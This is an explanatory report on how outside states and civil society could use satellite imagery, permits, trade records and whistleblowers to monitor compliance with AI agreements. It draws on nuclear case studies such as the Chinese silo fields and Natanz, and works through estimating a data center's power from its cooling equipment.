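# Open-Source Intelligence and Civil-Society Monitoring of Leading AI Powers

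## What is open-source monitoring, and why would states outside an AI agreement want it?

Open-source monitoring means checking on a government or a company using material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as purchased satellite images, building permits, company filings and trade records. It is best known from research on nuclear weapons. In 2021, for example, private analysts found 320 new missile silos in China, as Korda recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026). People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same methods. For instance, the research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, buildings that house chips specialized for training or running AI models.

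These methods matter for AI agreements because of a problem of trust. Suppose the few states that lead in AI agreed to limit its most advanced forms, or to reserve them for themselves. They might well inspect one another. An *excluded state* is a country with no part in running the agreement, or with fewer rights under it to develop advanced AI. It would have to take the leading states' word that they were complying, so it would have good reason to want its own way to check.

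No agreement of this kind exists yet, and the talks that might lead to one are between only the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen that November, their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In an opinion article on the September meeting, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) wrote that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation."

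Many of the likely outsiders are "AI middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term only for jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models. These jurisdictions therefore cannot regulate how such models are created, though their markets or laws may still affect how companies deploy them.

A draft treaty shows how little these countries might see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from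 on-site American and Chinese inspectors. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, would approve inspections of suspect sites and could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. That body would share what it learns about declared runs with those two governments. Other member states may receive sensitive information if the Council selects them for a discussion. States that never joined would be even further removed from this information, since the draft encourages members to look for dangerous AI work on those states' territory.

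Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join eventually, so few might remain wholly outside. But joining does not give a country a seat on the Council. The technical body may authorize runs above the ban's threshold for purposes it considers safe, unless the Council vetoes them. A member without a seat would presumably want to know how many such permissions exist and who holds them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a different agreement, one that the NATO states and China sign but some countries with much less capability do not. Finke also assumes that no signatory can remotely halt another's AI development. A great power's main reason to comply is then the damage that a violation would do to its reputation. This deters violations only if somebody discovers them and makes them public, and signatories that catch one another may prefer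 to settle the matter quietly.

Nuclear arms control has had a similar imbalance for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons, while the others accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with their own arms limits outside the IAEA, first by satellite and later through inspections they organized themselves. A third country without satellites had to rely on what the two governments chose to tell it.

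An excluded state would want accountability. Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that this requires a standard that people recognize as legitimate, information good enough to judge conduct by, and a penalty for whoever falls short. Monitoring supplies only the information. An agreement might supply the standard, although its members could dispute an outsider's right to invoke it. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability to those who entrusted someone with power from accountability to those whom the power affects, and excluded states could claim only to be affected. Penalties look harder to secure. "Transparency is not sufficient for effectiveness," they write, and they think small, poor countries lack the capacity to hold powerful actors to account systematically. They found that great powers were consistently subject to only two outside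 pressures, the judgment of peers and harm to reputation.

### Where the information could come from

Open-source monitoring produces *open-source intelligence*, or OSINT. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines OSINT as intelligence that comes exclusively from "publicly or commercially available information" and answers a specific intelligence need. Commercially available material can be expensive, and Korda, who counts nuclear weapons for the Federation of American Scientists, warns that the price of images can shut out individual researchers. Open-source monitoring appeals to states outside an agreement mainly because nobody at the site has to cooperate, and because a second analyst can buy the same image and check the first one's work.

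*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, used to check whether others keep an agreement. The phrase comes from Cold War treaties, which prohibited interference with these means without defining them exactly. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, explains that the vagueness was intentional and gave both sides some latitude about methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), extends the term to anything a state can do without the suspect's permission, including customs analysis and rewards for whistleblowers. National technical means in the usual, narrower sense favor rich countries, and a government that owns good satellites also decides which of its findings other governments see.

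Inspectors can learn more about a site than outside observers can, but the inspected state has to let them in, and somebody has to know where to send them. According to Baker's history, IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material at sites that states have declared, but depend partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret ones. An earlier version of the system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite images and open sources to locate suspect sites for inspectors to visit. A state outside the agreement could use the same methods to find sites, but would have no inspectors to send.

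Whistleblowers are one kind of *insider*, meaning a person, company or government inside the monitored program or agreement whose cooperation supplies information. Inspectors are also insiders, as is a member government that passes on a tip. Insiders can reveal things that no camera could. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of up to $58 billion a day in customer funds, leading to a $415 million settlement. But an insider chooses what to disclose and to whom. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues defines the whistleblowers it protects as those who inform the coalition or one of its members, so an engineer who took the same evidence to a non-member government would fall outside the definition.

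| Channel | Who must cooperate | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence | Nobody at the site, but companies must sell images and agencies must release records | Anyone, if the analyst publishes |
| National technical means | Nobody at the site, though treaty partners may promise not to interfere | The state that owns the equipment, and whomever it tells |
| Inspections | The inspected state and the site's operator | The inspecting body and the governments to which it reports |
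| Whistleblowers | A person with inside knowledge | Whomever that person tells |

Ulrich and colleagues also distinguish monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a policy judgment about whether a state has complied. They reserve verification for the governments that are party to an agreement. An excluded state can form its own opinion of the evidence, but it may have no formal procedure for presenting that opinion.

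### Data centers, chips and training runs

Frontier AI takes thousands of specialized chips, and the data centers that house them are the easiest part for outsiders to observe because they cannot move and need a lot of electricity and cooling. Satellite images can show construction, running equipment gives off heat, and the project may leave a trail of permits and power contracts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of construction as highly feasible, but considers the images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They may not even reliably distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling equipment is perhaps the best clue.

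Chips are small and travel by ordinary freight, so most evidence of where they go is in records. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for a surge of imports into a region that exceeds what its known facilities need, and financial records for large hardware purchases. They also list ways to evade both checks, such as shell companies, older chips and local manufacture. Researchers usually count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, one of which equals a single Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues would forbid any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are too few for satellites to find.

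A training run is even harder to detect because it is temporary. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 800 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and the building would look the same from the street afterwards. An analyst with a good measurement of the energy reaching a data center can estimate roughly how many operations its chips performed, but Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse estimates may reveal only large violations. The total also doesn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering questions from users of an old one. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need continuing physical access to determine that.

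### What satellites show

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Around 2010, the best images most buyers could afford had a resolution of about one meter, which Korda describes as enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to identify its type. Several companies now offer 25 centimeters or better, which is sharp enough to show people. Wasil and colleagues expect images with a resolution finer than one meter to show a data center's cooling units and the movement of computing equipment.

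Analysts also care about the revisit rate, which is how often a satellite or fleet can photograph the same place. Larger fleets can photograph a site more often, but their satellites usually carry smaller sensors. The rate analysts need depends on what they are looking for. Finke, drawing on Epoch AI's data, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far at around four months, so one clear picture a month should capture even that project several times before it is finished. Monthly pictures could easily miss a truckload of chips, which may arrive and be moved indoors within an hour.

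Most of these pictures are optical, meaning the satellite records reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. They are the easiest to interpret, but they need daylight and a clear sky. A radar satellite sends out its own pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. In synthetic aperture radar, the satellite collects echoes from many points along its path, and a computer combines them into one detailed scene. If the satellite later repeats the path, analysts can compare the two scenes and pick out very small changes in the ground. In Korda's example, an optical image shows only that a road into a facility exists, while the radar comparison shows that something disturbed its surface between the two dates, possibly construction or heavy vehicles.

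Thermal sensors record the heat a surface gives off, usually in much less detail than an optical image. They could help distinguish a working data center from an empty building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that constant computing and cooling may keep a working data center within a narrow temperature range all day, which would help identify it. Wasil and colleagues list ways an operator could evade this monitoring, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

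### Who does the watching

Research institutes, such as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, and NGOs like Korda's federation do much of the open-source monitoring in the nuclear field. Journalists also investigate, and they report the institutes' findings to a wider public. Commercial analysts serve customers such as the investors Ulrich and colleagues mention, who buy satellite data to count cars in Walmart parking lots. Anyone with money in AI companies has a similar reason to want to know whether a data center is on schedule.

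Local residents may be the most underrated observers. Wasil and colleagues group them with whistleblowers, but residents are not insiders and need no one's permission to watch a substation go up across the road. Many in the United States also have a motive to watch, because they oppose the projects. García Herrero reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data center projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, and people who are fighting a project tend to collect documents about it. In a country that punishes such disclosures, neighbors of a site may see just as much but publish far less.

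None of these observers is reliably right. Reading satellite data takes training, and Ulrich and colleagues worry about NGOs eager to use it on very small budgets. Grant and Keohane recall that in 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of its Brent Spar rig in the North Sea, alleging that it held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell had estimated. The campaign did costly damage to Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later had to admit that its number was much too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's.

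## How did outsiders expose nuclear and missile programs, and how much did they owe to insiders?

The search that uncovered China's new missile silos began when Hans Kristensen, who directs nuclear research at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), came across a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise. According to Korda, Kristensen matched details in the video to satellite images and found a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers that outside analysts had not identified before. The area is near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. In September 2019, FAS first described its silos, which are reinforced shafts that hold missiles upright, ready for launch, according to Kristensen and Korda (2021).

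Analysts learned at Jilantai what a Chinese silo looks like under construction. In August 2019 satellite images showed a hole six meters wide inside a shallower one about 15 meters across, and a month later a shelter stood over it. Crews covered the first four silos with solid, garage-like shelters. In early 2021 they switched to inflatable domes, like those over winter tennis courts, and put them up at ten more sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. The domes kept frost and sand off the fresh concrete and blocked the view from space, but they also gave analysts a large, unusual shape to look for elsewhere.

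### From one dome to three fields

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center, and Jeffrey Lewis, who ran the center's East Asia program, had worked together on a list of China's missile units. According to The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), the two then spent weeks studying commercial images of northwestern China and found a field of domes in the desert near the city of Yumen.

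Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, credit the discovery of the Yumen field to images from the company Planet, which photographs wide areas almost daily at about three meters per pixel. That is detailed enough to show a standard dome, which covers some 4,100 square meters and so fills about 460 pixels. Analysts could not have found the field with the sharpest images on the market, because each covered only about 30 square miles. The field spreads over roughly 700 square miles, so an analyst would have needed more than 20 such images to see it all and would first have had to know where it was.

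Eveleth counted about 120 sites, each roughly three kilometers from its nearest neighbor. A few images showed a circular pit before the dome went up over it, which was stronger evidence than a dome alone, since anyone can buy a dome. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from each of several partly buried buildings to ten of the sites, as one would expect if the buildings were launch-control centers. Lewis and Eveleth made one mistake. They told people that construction began after February 2021, then corrected themselves after checking older images and seeing work from March 2020 that they had overlooked.

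Korda found the next field near Hami, about 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen, but the evidence there was thinner. Domes stood over at least 14 sites and crews were preparing 19 more, and analysts estimated a total of about 110 by extending the grid across the rest of the complex, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. About 70 percent of the Hami silos were therefore predicted, not yet observed, when they made headlines, though the prediction proved correct.

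Rod Lee found the last of the three fields, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, in images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. His paper, *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, reported at least 29 sites, 13 of them under domes. Lee expected at least 30 to 36, because the Chinese missile force usually deploys launchers in groups of six or twelve, but the final number was far higher. He worked for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, so private analysts discovered only two of the three fields. However, Sentinel-2 images are free, so anyone could have checked his work.

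| Field | Who published it, in 2021 | First count | Count in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | James Martin Center, June 30 | About 120 | 120 |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists, July 26 | About 110, mostly projected | 110 |
| Hanggin Banner | China Aerospace Studies Institute, August 12 | At least 29 | 90 |

Some skeptics suggested that the sites were for windmills, which also stand at regular intervals. This was worth checking, since the Federation of American Scientists found other Chinese sites with a somewhat similar pattern that sharper images showed to be windmills. In July, a radar satellite had picked up some outlines beneath one dome at Yumen, but little was clear apart from the frame of its airlock. Better evidence came as crews removed the domes, more than 40 of them by late 2021. The exposed sites at Yumen had what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound, as at Jilantai.

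### How many silos hold missiles?

Overhead images can't show whether a closed silo contains a missile. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to build 4,600 shelters for 200 MX missiles and move the missiles among them so that Soviet planners wouldn't know which shelters to hit. Lewis leaned strongly toward the view that China was doing something similar, while Eveleth took no side. Kristensen and Korda were doubtful, asking why China would need more than one large silo field for this purpose.

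The images did not show which missile China intended for the silos, either. Lewis and Eveleth thought it was the DF-41, an intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads, and Pentagon officials said the same that August, according to The Washington Times (2021). The Pentagon now says the loaded silos contain DF-31-class missiles. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) generally assume one warhead for a DF-31 and up to three for a DF-41. On those assumptions, all 320 silos would hold 320 warheads if China filled them with DF-31s and up to 960 if it filled them with DF-41s.

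In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. FAS had been watching the same fields in commercial images and could not corroborate this. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggested that the Pentagon might be relying on human sources or intercepted signals. By July 2026 FAS had searched several kinds of images from several companies and had still seen no widespread loading, though its analysts say they may have missed it.

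An image from Russia shows the kind of evidence they would be looking for. In June 2026 a commercial satellite photographed a silo at Uzhur, in Siberia, with a missile-loading vehicle beside it. The vehicle's platform was upright and empty, and nearby were a crane and a red circular object resembling the covers that protect missile sections in transit. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, concluded that crews might have just loaded a Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile. The missile itself does not appear in the picture. Loading equipment doesn't stay at a silo for long, so a satellite has to pass at the right time under a clear sky. It would be unremarkable for satellites to miss loading at a few Chinese silos, but harder to explain if they missed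 it at more than 100, though this could happen if the crews were trying to avoid being seen.

Analysts sometimes need a government's information even to interpret what they can see. In April and May 2024, FAS noticed camouflage covers over more than 30 Yumen silos. The covers were too low for loading missiles, and FAS thinks crews were repairing the silo lids. It thinks so largely because of earlier news reports about a US intelligence assessment, which said that corruption in China's missile force had left some lids defective.

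FAS estimates that China has about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's "low 600s", but its estimate is only partly independent of the Pentagon's. The forces that Kristensen and colleagues can observe exceed 600 warheads only if they assign a large number, up to 160, to the new silos, which means assuming warheads for missiles they have not seen. They say so openly, and warn of an "echo chamber" in which governments and researchers build on one another's estimates without readers noticing.

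Official estimates have also been badly wrong. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. Outside estimates are useful partly because someone then has to show how the number was calculated.

### Counting American and Russian warheads

FAS does the same work on the other nuclear powers, including the United States, where it is based. Its analysts start with what a state has published or let slip, such as budgets, declassified documents, treaty declarations and parades. They add news reports, industry publications and satellite images. They then estimate how many launchers exist for each type of weapon and how many warheads belong to each launcher. The number of garages at China's DF-41 bases, for instance, suggests about 28 mobile launchers. Warheads in storage are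 harder to count because they may have no launcher.

The method had one very good test in 2010, when Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads for the US stockpile and the Obama administration declassified the real figure, 5,113. The estimate was off by about a quarter of one percent. But errors in the parts of a total can cancel out, and the United States publishes much more about its weapons than China does. Kristensen and colleagues are most confident in their numbers for the United States, Russia, Britain and France, less confident in those for China, and least confident in those for India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. That ranking follows how much information is available about each country, and much of the best information comes from the governments themselves.

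FAS now estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads and Russia 4,300, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). It also estimates where some weapons are based. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) places approximately 100 American tactical bombs at bases in Europe.

These estimates certainly owe something to insiders. FAS supplements its public sources with private conversations with officials "whenever possible". Readers cannot check those conversations or tell how much any of them changed an estimate. Treaty data also reach the public only because the parties agree to release them. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Analysts can still photograph Russian bases, but they have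 lost a set of official figures to check the images against.

### Two Russian launch sites

Russia's Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that President Vladimir Putin says has almost unlimited range. Nobody outside Russia had publicly identified where the military would deploy it until 2024, when Eveleth examined Planet satellite images of Vologda-20, a nuclear warhead store 475 kilometers north of Moscow. He saw what he took to be nine horizontal launch pads under construction next to the store, according to Reuters' *U.S. researchers find probable launch site of Russia's new nuclear-powered missile* (2024). On the podcast episode *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024), Eveleth called the site the "likely location" and credited Lewis with some of the reasoning.

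The discovery seems to have needed no tip, but the link between the pads and the missile was an inference. The Jamestown Foundation's *Launch Site of Russia's Mythical Nuclear-Powered 'Burevestnik' Cruise Missile Allegedly Found* objected that the whole missile project was impossible. Russia weakened that objection in October 2025 by announcing a long test flight. The objection also concerned the missile rather than the pads, which were being built next to a nuclear warhead store, whatever their purpose.

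Politicians' public statements helped much more in December 2025. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that Russia had nearly finished moving its Oreshnik missile system into Belarus and that Ukraine understood where it would go, but he did not give the location. A Reuters reporter asked Lewis's team whether they could find it, and *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, by Duitsman, Eveleth and Lewis, explains how they tried.

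The team's best clues came from the president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, who had mentioned about thirty candidate sites. The team had been looking at old Soviet bases built for a similar missile, but Belarus has only 15 of those, so officials must have considered other places, perhaps disused airfields. Lukashenko also said that he preferred somewhere near Russia's Smolensk region, and denied that the missiles were near Slutsk, where earlier reports had put them. These clues led the team to Krichev-6, a former airfield five kilometers from the Russian border. A small lumber mill had occupied it until August, when crews cleared most of the mill and began to build. They also completely rebuilt the rail terminal. The team considered this the strongest sign, because Russia's strategic missile units use such terminals and its army missile units generally don't.

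Reuters then confirmed the finding through its own reporting. The images alone would have left more doubt, because Belarus is cloudy in winter and the newest sharp picture was over a month old. The fenced area also looked too small for a full regiment of 12 launchers, so the team estimated two or three and suspected there was another site.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Seismometers can record the vibrations from an underground nuclear test at a great distance, whereas cameras are of limited use. Smaller explosions are harder to tell from earthquakes or mining blasts. This difficulty mattered politically in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration said that it could not adequately verify a complete test ban. At the time, the Soviet Union had never allowed American instruments near its main test site.

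In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed that each side would have three seismic stations around the other's main test site, in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC physicist, negotiated the agreement with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy and an adviser to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. By July American university seismologists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk, within about 200 kilometers of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Stations at Bayanaul and Karasu followed.

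The American scientists recorded no Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, and when it resumed in February 1987, it required them to switch off their instruments during the explosions. But they could still measure how well the stations would work. The sites had little background noise, and high-frequency waves, which help distinguish small explosions from earthquakes, traveled well through the local rock. In September 1987 the scientists recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, set off to test the stations. A one-kiloton nuclear test releases 50 to 100 times as much energy. The project made a strong case that nearby stations could detect very small tests if the host country allowed them to keep running.

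That proviso makes the project a poor example of monitoring without insiders. A private group proposed and ran it, and probably achieved more than the two governments would have at the time. But the group worked on Soviet soil with Soviet consent, and the Soviet authorities decided what it could record.

A recent dispute shows what outsiders can do without this kind of access. In February 2026, a senior US official accused China of conducting a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020. Kristensen and colleagues report that the international body that monitors for nuclear tests confirmed detecting two small seismic events nearby on that date, but said they were too weak for it to determine the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, could not rule out a small natural earthquake. China called the accusation groundless, and the United States has published no further evidence.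 A third country therefore has little basis for deciding which to believe. Seismometers much closer to Lop Nur would help, but China would have to allow them.

### A tip about Natanz

The exposure of Iran's uranium enrichment plant began with people who claimed to have inside information. On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group described the one at Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel.

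The exiles had given the plant's location but left its purpose unclear, and they had an obvious interest in making Iran look dangerous. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, searched commercial satellite images of the area and found a large construction site with huge halls below ground level. In December 2002 they published the images and concluded that Iran was building a plant to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges there.

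So the images corrected and strengthened the exiles' story. Anybody could now see that the site existed, whatever they thought of the exiles. But without the tip, Albright and Hinderstein would have had little reason to look there. Iran had only one such plant under construction, and analysts had no earlier Iranian example to compare it with, whereas they later had earlier examples when looking for Chinese silos. Crews were also going to cover the halls with earth, so the site would be easiest to recognize from above for only a short time.

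The source of the tip is also uncertain. The exile group credited its own sources inside Iran. Later press accounts said that Israeli intelligence had supplied the information, which would make the group a channel for a government that wanted to conceal its role. In either case, the public could verify that the building existed, but not who had chosen to expose it or what else that source knew and was withholding.

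### The 3,000-warhead mistake

Public material can also badly mislead people. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, drew wide attention with a study of the tunnels in which China hides its mobile missiles. He and his students had spent about three years collecting Chinese articles, television footage, military documents and satellite images. The tunnels were real, but Karber also suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most specialists believed it had a few hundred.

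Critics challenged both the number's sources and its plausibility. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, traced the Chinese-language sources to a single internet posting from 1995. Several pages repeated the figure, but they were copies of one another. Kristensen and other specialists pointed out that each warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that China had not produced nearly enough for 3,000.

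Later work supports that objection. A 2023 assessment by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put China's stock at about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium. Kristensen and colleagues think this might be enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, so it is hard to see how it could have had three times as many warheads in 2011.

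Tunnel length was the wrong thing to measure, because a long tunnel may hold many missiles or give a few missiles many places to hide. The 2021 silo researchers also couldn't tell from the structures how many missiles were inside. They reported the number of silos without claiming to know how many missiles they held, and their work has held up much better.

### Where the first lead came from

The first lead and the help that came later often had different sources, so they are worth separating. In the table, "public data" includes images that anyone could buy.

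| Case | Source of the first lead | What governments or insiders added |
|---|---|---|
| Jilantai, Yumen and Hami silos | Public data: a state television video, then satellite images | Apparent US confirmation, and claims about missiles inside |
| Hanggin Banner silos | Public data, read by an analyst at a US Air Force institute | The analyst's job |
| US stockpile estimate, 2010 | Public data: official records and images | Private conversations, then the declassified total |
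| Burevestnik site, 2024 | Public data: satellite images | Russia's own statements about the missile |
| Georgetown warhead claim, 2011 | Public data, misread | Nothing that supported 3,000 warheads |
| Natanz, 2002 | An exile group citing insiders, possibly relaying a government's intelligence | Inspectors' observations inside the plant |
| Oreshnik site, 2025 | Governments: statements by Zelenskyy and Lukashenko | Confirmation obtained by Reuters |
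| Missiles in the Chinese silos | A government: the Pentagon | No public proof so far |
| Suspected Chinese test of June 2020 | A government: the United States | No public proof so far |
| Kazakhstan seismometers, 1986 | A government: the Soviet Union admitted the equipment | Permission, with an off switch |

Outsiders have done best without help when they were looking for something large, above ground and repeated many times to a design they had seen before. The silo hunt is a difficult example because the hunters learned from Jilantai what deserved a closer look, much as Albright and Hinderstein did from the exiles' announcement. The Jilantai clue came from Chinese state television, which presumably did not intend to help. To learn what was inside a structure, analysts usually had to rely on a government's word or an inspector's visit.

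It also mattered that the silo hunters were exposing a rival of the United States. American officials had said since at least 2019 that China would double its arsenal, but they had not published the evidence. After the Hami discovery, US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear force, wrote that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", BusinessWorld reported. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing for Good Authority, think Strategic Command had probably known about the fields long before. It may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher policy toward China.

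An excluded state could not count on such confirmation if the United States and China were partners in an agreement and preferred to settle violations quietly. Its analysts would then have to persuade others using only their own evidence.

This record also overstates outsiders' success, since it cannot include sites that nobody has found. Jilantai, which analysts have watched closely since 2019, gives some idea of how long discovery can take. In July 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute called attention to two structures there with sliding rectangular roofs. They are too shallow for intercontinental missiles and may be meant for smaller ones, but their purpose is still uncertain. Construction started in late 2022 and looked nearly finished by late 2023, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious Rectangle 'Silos' Spotted At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base*. Satellite images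 existed throughout, but nobody published an analysis of them until more than two years after construction looked nearly finished.

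## How can outsiders measure an AI data center they have located?

Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate what is inside a data center, because its chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually stand outdoors. An analyst can count those machines, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the chips use and roughly how many chips there are.

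Epoch AI routinely measures data centers it has located, and its *Methodology* explains the calculation. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says the team often has little direct information about a site's power, so it first estimates power from the cooling. It can then use that figure to estimate the site's computing capacity and cost.

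### Three things to look for

Unlike a warehouse or a factory, a modern AI data center has three kinds of equipment together. The most useful is the cooling equipment, which from above looks like rectangular units with fans on top, usually beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, most of them diesel, stand in rows along the walls and are also rectangular, but have no visible fans. There should also be a substation nearby, where transformers change the voltage of grid electricity. American substations look like gray slabs with boxes and cables on top, while Chinese ones are often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

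Any one of these signs can mislead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a substation next to a data center may serve another facility, and a huge building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Heavy electricity use doesn't prove much either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that some cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 megawatts (MW, millions of watts).

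Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters wide, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and analysts usually have to buy recent images that sharp. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price at hundreds to several thousand dollars per image. A government could easily afford that to check one known site.

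### What permits and companies add

In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit documents list the number of generators and the power each can supply. Owners often install enough of them to run the whole site at its peak, so adding up their capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power that doesn't depend on the cooling. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak power. Applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Images can't show that number before crews clear the land.

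A permit describes what an owner plans to build, and owners change their plans. A picture of installed chillers is better evidence of a site's current capacity, although it gives a rougher estimate. Epoch AI therefore compares the two when both are available. Often they aren't, because some local governments don't post permits online, and publication practices vary even more between countries.

Utilities also sometimes publish helpful details. In July 2024, the company that supplies electricity to Memphis, Tennessee, marked two substations on a satellite image of the area around Colossus, a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI. One could supply 8 MW, and the other was planned to supply 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists later found that a third substation was about the same size as the 150 MW one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans,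 but the utility had announced them months before the image used for the comparison was taken, so the estimate was not a blind test of the method.

The most exact numbers often come from the companies. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, described the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report, and Musk has posted about xAI's sites on X. These statements are public, but they come from insiders, and a company that wanted to keep a project quiet would not make them.

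### From cooling towers to megawatts

Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's appearance is a good guide to how much heat it can remove. What matters is the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The estimate of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws, then follows from a short formula:

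IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The last term accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which means a site needs more cooling than its computers alone would require. Multiplying IT power by another ratio gives the peak power of the whole facility. Epoch AI normally sets this ratio at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for everyone else.

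Epoch AI tried its cooling model on one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. A sharp image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these measurements to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document offers a way to check this number, since it gives the amount of water that the towers can handle, 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers conventionally count three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion takes two steps:

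144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = about 212 MW

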